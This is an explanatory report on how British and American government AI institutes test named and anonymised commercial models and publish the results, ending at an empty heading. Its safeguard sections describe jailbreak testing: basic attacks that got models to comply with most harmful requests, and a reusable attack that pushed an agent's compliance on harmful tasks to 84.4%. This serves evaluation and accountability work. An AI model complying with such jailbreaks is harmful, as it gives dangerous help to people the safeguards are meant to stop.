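# How government AI institutes publish findings about named commercial models

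## What the institutes are and how they get access to commercial models

Several governments run public institutes that test commercial AI models, mostly the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their staff look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyber-attack or make a biological weapon, and for weaknesses in the companies' protections. Most of the published findings about particular models come from two of these institutes, one British and one American. Both need a company's consent to see a model before its release, so their findings are often about products whose makers gave them access. This raises the question of whether either institute has ever publicly contradicted a safety claim by a company of its own country. A safety claim here means a company's public statement about a model's risk level or the strength of its protections.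 The terms of access help explain why the institutes publish what they do.

### The British and American institutes

Britain's institute was the first. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, launched it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. "UK AISI" refers to it under both names. It had about two dozen researchers in February 2024, when it described its methods in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, and on its website it now reports over 100 technical staff.

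According to ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024), the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) launched in November 2023. It followed an executive order by President Biden and was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still inside NIST (NIST, 2025).

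Lutnick's reasons were political as much as administrative. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* he complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and he promised that these would no longer limit innovators. The remit in the same statement combines jobs that do not sit easily together. CAISI was to test AI systems for national security risks, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It was also to be the industry's main point of contact in the government, and to defend American technology abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". The duty to assess capabilities covered American and adversary systems alike, but the duty to look for security vulnerabilities and backdoors named only adversaries' systems. (Elsewhere in the statement the department did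 speak of finding vulnerabilities in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad", so the gap may be one of emphasis.)

CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name presumably follows from President Trump's executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they had written "Artificial Intelligence", which Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes. The remit on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is nearly word for word the 2025 one, with "SI" in place of "AI". Who directs the work may be changing more than the remit. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (12 October 2026) relays a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White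 House.

The two institutes have worked together from early on. In *Our First Year* (November 2024), UK AISI's director, Ilott, and chief technology officer, Leung, wrote that their institute had signed an agreement with US AISI that April to make their testing "interoperable", and that the institutes had since run several joint exercises. They also counted ten such institutes worldwide.

### What the institutes test

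In a capability test, evaluators measure what a model can do, whether or not its maker would want it to. The simplest version is an automated set of questions. UK AISI put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models from 2021 to 2023 and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. The results show a trend in knowledge but little about danger, since a model may answer exam questions well and still be no help in a laboratory. So the institute also uses red-teaming, in which experts spend time trying to get dangerous help from the model, and human uplift studies. Ilott and Leung compared uplift studies to randomised controlled trials. Novices or computer science undergraduates attempt a potentially harmful task with the model's help, and researchers measure whether they do better than they could with a search engine.

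Agent tests are another kind of capability test, for models that act over many steps with tools such as a web browser. In an early demonstration, the research lab METR gave an agent a single instruction, to steal the login details of a student volunteer. In one run the agent planned the attack, researched the student accurately and drafted an email asking for the login details, but then failed to finish setting up an email account and a fake university website. UK AISI showed this kind of work at the 2023 summit and was careful to call it a demonstration.

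Safeguards are measures meant to make a model refuse or block harmful requests. A safeguard test measures how hard they are to get past, and a jailbreak is an input designed to get past them. Before February 2024, UK AISI and the company Faculty AI tested the safeguards of models that the institute did not name. Basic prompting broke the safeguards immediately. More sophisticated jailbreaks took a couple of hours and required fairly little skill. In some cases the safeguards never triggered, so no jailbreak was needed.

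Capability tests and safeguard tests are easy to confuse, which can make findings appear to contradict company claims when they don't. Developers often give the American body models with their safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure the models' underlying capabilities. If such a model helps with a cyber-attack, that does not refute a company's claim that the version on sale refuses to help. To refute that claim, testers would have to get past the safeguards of the version on sale. A capability test can, however, directly check a company's claim that a model is not capable of something.

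Either kind of test can take place before or after a model's public release. Testing before release, called pre-deployment testing, is more valuable to an institute because the company can still fix what the testers find. Consent also matters most at this stage, because anyone can test a model once it is public, though not usually with the safeguards off. At release, most large developers also publish a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. The public may therefore learn the results of a government test from the institute's own report or from a system card, where the company chooses which results to mention and how to phrase them. An institute's own report may name the model or hide which model produced which result.

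### The terms of access

The institutes and developers have announced several agreements, but only the broad British memoranda are public in full, and these have the least to do with testing.

| Agreement | Full text public? | On publishing test results | On confidentiality | On feedback to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI with Anthropic and with OpenAI, August 2024 | Apparently not | Nothing announced | Nothing announced | Planned, in collaboration with UK AISI |
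| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Apparently not | Nothing announced | Testing in classified settings possible | "Information-sharing" and voluntary product improvements |
| DSIT with Anthropic, February 2025 | Yes | Nothing | Nothing | Joint work to understand and reduce risks |
| DSIT with OpenAI, July 2025 | Yes | Nothing | Nothing | A possible programme of technical information sharing |
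| DSIT with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Yes | Nothing | Data protection law only | Exchange of technical information |
| UK AISI with Google DeepMind on research, announced with the DSIT memorandum | Apparently not | Joint research publications | Nothing announced | Shared data and ideas |

The American agreements of August 2024 set the pattern. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding under which US AISI would receive major new models "prior to and following their public release". US AISI would also work with the companies on ways to evaluate and reduce risks, and suggest safety improvements to their models. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, pointed out at the time that the agreements were not legally binding. Any terms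 on whether US AISI could publish its findings, or whether the companies could read drafts or remove passages, remain secret.

NIST has a standard form for joint research with companies, the Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), but it is not a reliable guide to the terms of the 2024 documents. Under a CRADA, NIST and a company share a research project, and each usually contributes something to it. NIST requires the project to fit its mission and pose no conflict of interest for the agency or its research staff. NIST called the 2024 documents memoranda of understanding, however, and its announcement does not link them to the CRADA form. Even if they did follow it, the template, NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), allows exceptions and changes to the terms, so a company could have negotiated to remove or tighten a general rule on reviewing results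 before publication.

On 5 May 2026 the American body, by then called CAISI, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives more operational detail than the 2024 announcement. CAISI would test models before and after release, evaluators from across the government could take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of interagency experts, would give feedback. NIST also said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The terms Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to in 2024 may therefore no longer apply.

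According to that announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. UK AISI had tested 16 models in its first year. Nobody outside can list them all, so the published reports are a selection made by the institutes, perhaps with the developers.

DSIT has published the full texts of the British memoranda, though they mostly cover subjects other than access to models. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) mainly concerns better online services for citizens, and one clause continues Anthropic's existing research partnership with UK AISI. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) covers infrastructure and the use of AI in government. Its closing section promises joint work on security risks and lists steps that this work "may include".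 The strongest wording on access is in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which runs for 36 months and commits the company to giving UK AISI "priority technical access" to its most advanced models. It also covers a version of Google's Gemini model built around the national curriculum for England.

All three memoranda are voluntary, not legally binding, and "without prejudice" to binding agreements. This leaves room for a separate contract, such as a confidentiality agreement, to govern the testing itself. The testing also began before the memoranda. By November 2024, Ilott and Leung were naming OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as companies that had worked with UK AISI on tests. Some arrangement must have covered that work, even if only an informal one, and its terms are not public.

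Google DeepMind signed a further memorandum with UK AISI alone, and this one does mention publications. According to the institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, the two will jointly publish research on topics such as monitoring a model's written-out reasoning and AI's effect on the economy. These would be joint research papers, not government reports on how Google's latest model performed in a test.

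Google DeepMind is also hard to classify as a domestic partner, meaning a developer that has an access agreement with an institute in its own country. It is the obvious British candidate because its headquarters are in London, but the company that signed with DSIT is Google LLC, of Mountain View, California. The American body does not have this problem because every partner it has announced is American or American-owned.

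### What UK AISI promises to publish

The agreements are either not public or don't cover publication, so the best evidence of how an institute thinks about it is UK AISI's statement of February 2024. UK AISI said it would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate the tests. It aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security information. It would give developers feedback but would not guarantee its accuracy, and it took no responsibility for their release decisions. It described itself as a secondary check and "not a regulator".

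Companies were not promised a certificate either. UK AISI said that its tests were not comprehensive and that it did not aim to call any system "safe". Ilott and Leung repeated this nine months later: "We never endorse the safety of a particular AI model." The institute thus avoids lending its authority to a product, which is sensible given how young the science is. But because it never calls a model safe, it cannot show concern by declining to do so. Readers looking for open disagreement may therefore find worrying and reassuring results reported in much the same neutral prose.

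In January 2026 a member of Parliament noted that Google DeepMind had given UK AISI early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The junior minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it tests or can access, citing commercial and security sensitivities. He added that UK AISI aims to publish results where those sensitivities allow (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026, on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records). So even the fact that a test took place can be confidential.

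The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, criticised UK AISI's voluntary testing arrangement in May 2024. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reports its argument that developers can game a benchmark by training on its questions, that a small change to a model can alter its behaviour unpredictably, and that safety depends on where and how people use a system. It also objected that UK AISI could access a model only if the company agreed, and could not block a release or attach conditions to one. Politico had reported that three of the four major developers had failed to provide the early access they had promised. The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that testing was "only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute".

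UK AISI conceded much of the first part, writing in a post that it was "acutely aware" that a model might behave differently in real-world use than in its tests. That does not answer the point about consent.

The complaint about broken promises looks weaker now, because developers have since given the British and American institutes many models, including unreleased ones and ones without safeguards. "Only meaningful" was probably always too strong, since a company can learn from a voluntary test and act on it, and a government learns something whether or not the company acts. But the institutes still depend on developers for access. By late 2024 the British government was planning to put UK AISI on a statutory footing, which Ilott and Leung called critical to giving it enough power and independence. In 2026, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing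 body* reported that a developer had declined to hand over a model.

A company that can refuse an institute access to its next model has some leverage over what the institute publishes about the current one, even if no contract mentions drafts. The published terms cannot show whether any company has used that leverage.

### Sight, comment and approval

Contact between an institute and a developer is not always interference. A developer has advance sight if it sees the findings before the public does, a right of comment if it can also suggest changes that the institute is free to reject, and a power of approval if it can stop publication.

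Under the agreements just described, companies can hardly avoid learning some findings before publication. US AISI planned to suggest safety improvements to Anthropic and OpenAI, and a company would struggle to act on such advice without knowing what the testers found. It could learn this without seeing a draft report. Letting developers comment on a draft can help everyone, because they can correct the testers' mistakes, such as naming the wrong version of the model. But outside readers can't tell whether a comment corrected a fact or softened the wording.

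None of the published texts gives a developer the right to approve a report, and none rules it out. UK AISI's 2024 statement restricts the publication of proprietary information, but UK AISI did not explain there who decides what counts as proprietary. If the developer decides, it has a partial right of approval, since it can block passages but not the report as a whole.

All this means that a reader has to judge a developer's part in a government report mostly from the report and its surroundings. Whether the model has a name in it is the plainest sign. A finding about an anonymous model cannot contradict any particular company, however damning it is. The number of days between a model's release and the report matters as well, because a warning on release day can reach people who are deciding whether to use the model, while one that arrives months later may describe a product that its maker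 has already replaced. (Some companies release to selected customers first, so the count needs a stated starting point.)

UK AISI's original agenda covered chemical and biological misuse, cyber-attacks, effects on society, autonomous systems and safeguards. Readers can check a report against that list, but a missing subject is hard to interpret. If biology is absent, the result may have been alarming, the institute may have withheld it under its ordinary rule on sensitive information, or it may not have run the test. The absence is worth recording, but it does not show which explanation is correct.

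The wording of an institute's verdict needs the closest reading because it may state a measurement, such as "the model solved more tasks than its predecessor," or a judgment, such as "the safeguards are inadequate." If a company has called its safeguards strong, only the judgment openly contradicts the company's claim. A measurement may still be incompatible with a company's claim, but readers have to make that comparison themselves.

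The last sign is documented contact with the developer. Examples are a note that the company supplied the model, a line thanking it for comments, or a system card that quotes the institute's results on the day of release, which the company could hardly have done without seeing them first. The lack of such a record is weak evidence that there was no contact, given that a British minister will not confirm which models his institute has tested.

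## The UK's anonymised results of May 2024

UK AISI's first published test results covered five models and named none of them. They appeared on 20 May 2024, the day before Britain and South Korea opened a two-day AI summit in Seoul. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024) described the five as large language models that "major labs" had released and the public was already using, and called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow.

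UK AISI ran the tests in April 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024), which its chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote for the same day as the results post. He called the post "headline results" from a baseline exercise. He also mentioned an earlier test of an advanced model before its release, and promised to share more about such testing "in due course".

### Cyber, science and agent tests

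For the cyber tests, UK AISI used capture-the-flag challenges, a common training exercise in computer security. The solver must do some technical work, such as writing a script, to reach a file and find a piece of text, the "flag", hidden in it. The institute used 83 public challenges aimed at high-school students, 12 public ones aimed at university students and 10 private ones that experts had written for it. Each model had three attempts at a challenge and passed if any of them succeeded. The most capable models solved more than half of the high-school challenges. On the university challenges, they could sometimes reverse-engineer a file but could not solve the other kinds of problem.

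The private challenges were a check against memorisation, since the public ones and their answers may have been in the models' training data. The models did about as well on the private set as on the public one, so UK AISI thought leaked solutions were unlikely to explain the scores. It was the right check to run, though ten challenges is a small sample.

The chemistry and biology test had over 600 private questions on basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry and lab automation. Experts with doctorates or relevant work experience also answered questions, with web search and up to an hour for each. Most models did about as well as the experts. Green was marginally weaker, and Yellow gave incomplete or partly complete answers more often than the experts or the other models. Purple beat the experts at coming up with ideas in advanced biology. On questions about writing code for lab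 robots, models sometimes invented function names.

The comparison with experts is less solid than the headline phrase "expert-level knowledge" suggests. An automated grader based on a language model marked the answers. It passed less than 1% of the answers that human markers had judged wrong, but it often disagreed with them about what counted as partly right. Agreement between the grader and the humans was 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, against 0.8 between the humans. Yellow's poor results came from those partial marks. The human baseline was also small, with only two or three experts per question in three of the four subject groups. UK AISI acknowledged that the questions tested "knowledge retrieval", and said it wanted to move on to longer scientific planning and was already running uplift studies.

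Only Purple, Green and Blue took the agent tests. UK AISI sorted software tasks by the time a human expert would need: under an hour for short ones, such as making a web server, and from four to 20 hours for long ones, such as building a web app. Purple and Blue completed 20–40% of the short tasks and Green under 10%. No model completed a long task. The models often planned the long tasks well but then tested their work too little or failed to correct early mistakes, and sometimes they treated a subtask as finished when it wasn't. (The write-up is inconsistent about Green. One sentence has it attempting both lengths of task, and a later one has it skipping the long ones.)

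### Safeguard tests

UK AISI tested the safeguards of Red, Purple, Green and Blue, but did not explain why it left out Yellow. The researchers took harmful questions from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and from a private set about particular dangerous capabilities. They asked the questions plainly and then again with simple attacks.

Without attacks, most models complied with relatively few requests, but Green answered up to 28% of the private questions. With the attacks, all four models complied with almost every question at least once in five tries. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* put the rate at 90–100%, a figure presumably taken from UK AISI's chart, since it isn't in the text.

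That figure measures whether a model complied at least once in five tries, so it does not mean that the model complied nine times out of ten. If a model complies on 40% of tries and each try is independent, the chance that it complies at least once in five is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The five-try rate is arguably the better measure for security, because someone who wants dangerous help can ask again. The first-try rate, which UK AISI also measured, is more useful for judging how a model usually behaves.

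A model that complies with a harmful request may still give a wrong answer. The harmful questions had no reference answers to mark against, so the researchers tried the same attacks on harmless questions about similar subjects and found no substantial fall in accuracy. UK AISI concluded that models "may supply correct as well as compliant information".

Its summary was blunter: "All tested LLMs remain highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks". Strictly, this covers only the four models in the safeguard tests, but Computer Weekly applied it to all five, an understandable reading of "all tested LLMs". Most of the other findings are measurements, but "highly vulnerable" is a judgment, and about as harsh as an institute's language gets. Because the models were anonymised, UK AISI could write it without accusing any company.

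### The developers' part

UK AISI wrote that it had "shared detailed findings for their model with each developer" so that the developers could assess and improve the models' safety. Each company had its own results by the time of publication, and probably earlier. UK AISI did not say whether any developer read a draft, suggested changes or agreed to the publication. It did not strictly need their agreement to run the tests, because the models were already public.

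The post reported that simple attacks worked on every model in the safeguard tests, but it ended with a disclaimer that the work "does not provide any assurance that a model is 'safe' or 'unsafe'". UK AISI's February policy had ruled out only the word "safe".

UK AISI also said it was building an external advisory panel to peer-review future publications, in addition to the checks by its own research directors and government experts. Outside reviewers had presumably not checked the May results.

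### What a reader could do with the colours

The colours stay the same from test to test, so a reader can compare the models with one another. Leaving aside the cyber scores, the comparison looks like this:

| Model | Chemistry and biology | Agent tasks | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Similar to experts | Not tested | Gave way to simple attacks |
| Purple | Similar to experts, better on one topic | 20–40% of short tasks, no long ones | Gave way to simple attacks |
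| Green | Marginally weaker than experts | Under 10% of short tasks | Gave way to simple attacks; answered up to 28% of private harmful questions without one |
| Blue | Similar to experts | 20–40% of short tasks, no long ones | Gave way to simple attacks |
| Yellow | More incomplete or partial answers than experts | Not tested | Not tested |

Green was weaker than Purple and Blue as an agent and slightly weaker than the experts in science. It also refused harmful requests less reliably, so the less capable model was not safer, at least in this small group.

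Such comparisons don't help someone choosing a chatbot, because they can't tell which product was Green. Nobody can compare the results with a company's safety claims either, or work out how long after a model's release the report appeared, as they could if the model were named. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that outsiders did not know whether UK AISI had tested the latest versions. It quoted the BBC's technology editor, Zoe Kleinman, who doubted that GPT-4o or Google's Project Astra was among them. The dates support her on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in mid-May, after the April tests.

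Officials later confirmed that the institute's first-year tests had included an OpenAI model (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). This does not establish that an OpenAI model was among the colour-named models in the May results, since the first-year tests included other exercises.

The anonymity probably kept more from the public than from the developers, though this is an inference. A company that had the detailed findings for its own model could match them to the published charts, work out which colour represented that model, and see how it ranked against four unnamed rivals.

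The safeguard result was somewhat informative even without the models' names. If four models from major developers were all vulnerable to simple attacks, a reader in May 2024 had good reason to suspect the same of any popular chatbot. But any company could imply that its model was not among the four, and outsiders could not check.

### Why UK AISI might have withheld the names

UK AISI wrote in the post that "models are anonymised" but gave no reason. Computer Weekly reported that the institute declined to say which companies' models it had tested. Hogarth's comment in that article was about the institute having "been able to share some details" with the public for the first time.

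Ministers have given general reasons for holding information back, but none of them explains the decision to anonymise the May results. Eleven days before the post, Viscount Camrose told the House of Lords about the same exceptions as in the February policy, for proprietary, sensitive and national security information, according to Parallel Parliament. Ilott and Leung wrote that November that UK AISI could not release all its results because they often contained sensitive material. That is a reason to withhold a result, but it does little to explain publishing one without the model's name. In March 2026, when a member of Parliament asked about an assessment of xAI's model Grok, the minister repeated his January answer, according to Parallel Parliament's *Grok* (2026).

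None of these fits the May post very well. A public chatbot's answers to a tester are hardly a trade secret, so "proprietary" seems the wrong word for them. Readers have to infer the more plausible reasons.

UK AISI most likely anonymised the models to protect its access to the companies' next ones, though no document shows this. That access depended on the companies' goodwill and was uncertain in May 2024. Hogarth wrote of "real engagement" from the companies, but there were also complaints that month about broken promises of early access. On 28 May a committee of MPs expressed "major concern" that the institute could not access developers' future models, according to Research Professional News. The institute therefore had an obvious motive not to embarrass the companies with its first set of results.

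Fairness to the companies is a better argument for withholding the names. UK AISI did not give every model the same tests. It built a separate attack for each one, so a difference in compliance could reflect a better attack as much as weaker safeguards. Yellow's poor science result depended on the marks that the automated grader assigned least accurately. Newspapers would have ranked the named models whatever the caveats. But UK AISI was confident enough in the differences to publish them under colour names, with tests of statistical significance, and it could have attached the same caveats to the real names.

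UK AISI might also have worried about misuse, since naming Green would have told people which product would answer harmful questions without any special effort. This is a serious reason for a delay, and UK AISI had already told the developer what was wrong. It is a weaker reason for permanent anonymity, since a model's weaknesses matter less once its developer has fixed or replaced it. The post still identifies the models only by colour, although UK AISI has since added a note about its 2025 change of name. Six months after the post, UK AISI and its American counterpart published some safeguard results for a named model, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it did not object in principle to publishing such results.

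UK AISI could have named the five models without matching them to their results, which would have told readers whose products were tested while hiding the rankings. But the safeguard finding, for which names mattered most, applied to all four models in that test, so listing those four would have identified each of them as "highly vulnerable".

Anonymising the results mainly weakens accountability. The UK government's founding document for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, justified it by pointing to governments' role in providing "publicly accountable evaluations". UK AISI has also argued that independent tests support public confidence by verifying companies' claims about capabilities and safety. The public can't check those claims against tests of unnamed models. Ministers may still be able to, since the institute reports to the technology secretary and they can presumably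 learn the names. One minister, Saqib Bhatti, told Tech.eu that testing would inform legislation, which would come "eventually".

Three days before the post, the Ada Lovelace Institute published *Safety first?*, a critique of voluntary testing. In a passage quoted by Computer Weekly, *Safety first?* reports that many evaluators the institute had interviewed thought current practices served companies better than the public or regulators. Their complaint concerned test design rather than the naming of models, but anonymous results do little to address it.

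On balance, anonymising the models was defensible for a first exercise with a new grader, uneven coverage and no outside review. Keeping the names secret indefinitely is harder to defend, because after two years of rapid releases few people probably still use those models.

### Anonymity in the Frontier AI Trends Report

UK AISI has since named models in reports about a single system, such as its September 2026 post on GPT-6 Astra, but it has kept pooled results anonymous. The main example is its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which draws on tests of more than 30 systems over two years. This time UK AISI explained that it left out model and company names because it wanted to show broad trends and not to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers". This is reasonable for charts that track the best score at each date, where names would add little.

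The chapter on safeguards, by contrast, compares particular systems. UK AISI describes two leading models released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find a way past the first model's protections against biological misuse, and over seven hours for the second, which UK AISI calls Model B. The institute attributes such differences mostly to how much effort companies put in and which models they choose to protect. It adds that some recent systems still fell to "basic and widely accessible jailbreaks".

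A customer or a member of Parliament would want to know which companies those were. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives transparency and public trust as reasons for publishing the report, but the report does not identify the companies. The same chapter names OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of companies whose added layers of protection had led to progress.

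## The joint US–UK report on upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024

On 19 November 2024, six months after the anonymised results, US AISI and UK AISI published test results for a named model, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which both institutes had tested before its public release. Their technical report runs to 47 pages. US AISI published a summary for general readers, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, alongside the report, and UK AISI posted the same summary on its own site that day.

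This was the first time the US and UK institutes had shared results from testing the same unreleased model, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). MLex's quotation marks around "joint" are fair, because the institutes worked together on methods and on interpreting the results, but each ran its own tests, and almost every finding comes from only one of them.

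### What Anthropic saw before release

US AISI and UK AISI did the work during what they called "a limited period of access" to a pre-release version. They gave neither its length nor its starting date. Their staff ran trial versions of the tests, fixed the faults they found, ran the full set, and then reviewed the results and prepared a report. They shared "initial findings" with Anthropic before it released the model on 22 October 2024, and they published 28 days after that release. (In one place they gave the release date as 10 October. This is a slip, since the same sentence includes the model's technical name, which ends in 20241022.)

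Anthropic therefore saw at least some findings before publication. The institutes did not mention any comments from the company on a draft, or any need for its approval. They also did not explain why the report came out four weeks after the model. They listed preparing a report among the steps of the access period, so some version of it probably existed by release day. The two governments may have needed the time to edit and clear a long technical document. Anthropic may also have commented on it during those weeks, but no source shows that it did.

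It isn't clear whether Anthropic changed the model in response. The institutes warned that they had tested a pre-release version and that an updated one might give different results.

Anthropic mentioned the two institutes' testing in its release announcement and in its *Model Card Addendum*, the system card for the upgraded model, but neither document includes any of their results. In the addendum, Anthropic also judged that the model did not need the next level of safeguards in the company's safety policy. Customers could not read the institutes' findings until four weeks after the release.

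### The capability tests

The institutes tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four areas and compared it with the older version from June 2024 and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, though not every test included all three.

| Area | US AISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,166 public multiple-choice questions in five sets: below human experts on three sets, similar on one, slightly better on one | Findings withheld |
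| Cyber | 40 public challenges: solved 32.5%, against 35% for the best comparison model | 47 challenges, 32 of them private: solved 90% of the easiest group and 36% of the next, against 82% and 29% |
| Software and AI development | 9 machine-learning tasks: average score 57%, against 48% | Software engineering 66%, against 64%; general reasoning 47%, against 35% |
| Safeguards | Four attacks: at least half the responses under each scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for helpfulness | Main attack: 77.8% and 71.8% compliance on two question sets at the first try |

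The American biology questions came from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical research tasks such as reading tables in papers and correcting laboratory protocols. US AISI gave the model software tools for two of the five question sets. The tools made no clear difference on the questions about cloning DNA, but on the questions about DNA and protein sequences they raised the model's accuracy above that of the human experts. Because the experts could skip questions and the models had to answer all of them, US AISI credited the experts for each skipped question with the probability of guessing it correctly.

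These results are weak evidence about biological weapons, as US AISI acknowledged, because it tested practical research skills and left out "unequivocally risky activities". UK AISI probably had more relevant evidence, given its private question set and uplift studies. But this time it said only that it was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". It gave no reason in the report or the summary, though its policy on sensitive information is the obvious explanation.

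The cyber challenges were again exercises in finding a hidden "flag". UK AISI's experts graded each by the skill it required. The easiest group suited a technical person without security training, such as a software engineer, and the next suited an "apprentice" with one to three years in the field. A model passed a challenge if any of ten attempts succeeded. The summary gives only the apprentice result, 36% against 29%. There were 14 apprentice challenges, so the difference is one challenge, five solved against four. US AISI's result differed in the other direction, 32.5% against 35% of 40 challenges. That is also a difference of one challenge, and US AISI wrote that it was smaller than the measurement error. Neither institute found clear evidence that the upgrade had improved the model's hacking ability overall.

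The American challenges came from professional-level competitions, with recorded times for the fastest human team on each. No model solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the fastest team more than 75 minutes. UK AISI staff also helped the model with tasks it had failed, to see how much help it needed. On one task, it consistently found two of three weaknesses but could not exploit the third, even with hints. On another, it could not finish even after staff gave it the right strategy and part of the code. These trials are more informative than the percentages because a person who misuses a model can help it in the same way.

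US AISI tested software skills by asking the model to improve other machine-learning models, scoring it on a scale where 0% is the starting point and 100% the best human result. The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57%. US AISI gave the best score among the comparison models as 48% in its headline but 46% in the detailed results, and found no statistically significant improvement over the older Sonnet either way. UK AISI found the clearest gain in general reasoning, which covered tasks such as finding information and using faulty tools. It reported problems with its data, including that the models had attempted some tasks fewer times than planned.

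The institutes tuned their test software mainly for the two versions of Sonnet to avoid missing a dangerous improvement in the new model. This makes the comparison with OpenAI's models unreliable, and the institutes told readers not to use it to choose between products.

### The safeguard results

When US AISI made harmful requests to the upgraded Sonnet directly, 98% of the responses got the lowest score for helpfulness, so the safeguards worked against direct requests.

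In its main test, UK AISI took an attack it had developed against the older Sonnet from a publicly known strategy and used it unchanged on the new model. It drew its questions from HarmBench, the public benchmark it had also used in May, and from a private set about criminal activity that it had written in consultation with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. It also tried two other public attacks more briefly.

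| Attack and questions | Success counted within | Older Sonnet | Upgraded Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main attack, HarmBench | 1 try | 98.7% | 77.8% |
| Main attack, HarmBench | 5 tries | Not stated | 97.8% |
| Main attack, criminal activity | 1 try | 97.1% | 71.8% |
| Main attack, criminal activity | 5 tries | Not stated | 85.3% |
| Second attack, HarmBench | 1 try | 25.0% | 35.7% |
| Second attack, HarmBench | 5 tries | 35.7% | 60.7% |
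| Third attack, a different set | 20 tries | 53% | 19% |

The upgraded model resisted two attacks better than the older model did, and one attack less well. The improvement against the main attack is doubtful because UK AISI had built that attack for the older model. The institute cautioned that the lower success rate on the upgraded model might mean only that the attack had transferred imperfectly. An attacker who adapted it to the upgraded model would probably have succeeded more often.

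With an independent 71.8% chance of success on each try at a criminal-activity question, at least one of five tries would have succeeded more than 99% of the time. The actual figure was 85.3%, so the attack failed all five times on about 15% of those questions. UK AISI thought this might be because it had designed its attacks for technical questions, which are less common in that set.

As in May, UK AISI checked whether the attack made the model's answers worse, this time using GPQA, a benchmark of difficult but harmless science questions. The attack barely reduced the model's accuracy, from 60.6% to 60.1%.

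The agent results were worse for Anthropic. UK AISI and the security company Gray Swan AI had built AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks that a model carries out step by step with simulated tools. UK AISI raised the model's compliance from 12.9% to 84.4% with a simple attack that it could reuse across tasks. The model's score for how well it did the harmful work rose from 5.8% to 70.6%. The simulated tools made the tasks easier than real crimes would be.

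An automated grader produced the question-and-answer figures, but UK AISI staff checked at least 80 responses that the grader had marked compliant for each combination of model, question set and attack. For the main attack on the upgraded model, they confirmed more than 90% of the marks they checked. Even if one in ten of the grader's compliant marks was wrong, the first-try compliance rate on HarmBench would still be about 70%.

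US AISI tested four attacks, again with HarmBench questions. Under each attack, at least half the responses scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for helpfulness, and at least 14% scored 5. A score of 4 required comprehensive and accurate detail, so these answers were useful, at least according to the grader. The report comes closest to a replication with one of these attacks, which was also UK AISI's main one. The two teams used different graders on the same kinds of questions, and both found that the attack worked.

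The American grader deserves less confidence than the British one. US AISI tuned it until its scores roughly matched the staff's scores for 50 responses, then measured agreement on those same 50. The staff had scored them by intuition, without a written standard. According to the published counts, the grader and the staff disagreed about whether a response scored at least 4 for four of the 50. They would probably disagree more often on new responses, though hardly enough to make these results a success for the safeguards.

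The grader was a version of the upgraded Sonnet that Anthropic had not released. US AISI called it "helpful-only" and used it because a model with the usual safeguards might have refused to read the worst material. Anthropic had evidently given US AISI access to this version as well as an early copy of the product.

### How the institutes worded the findings

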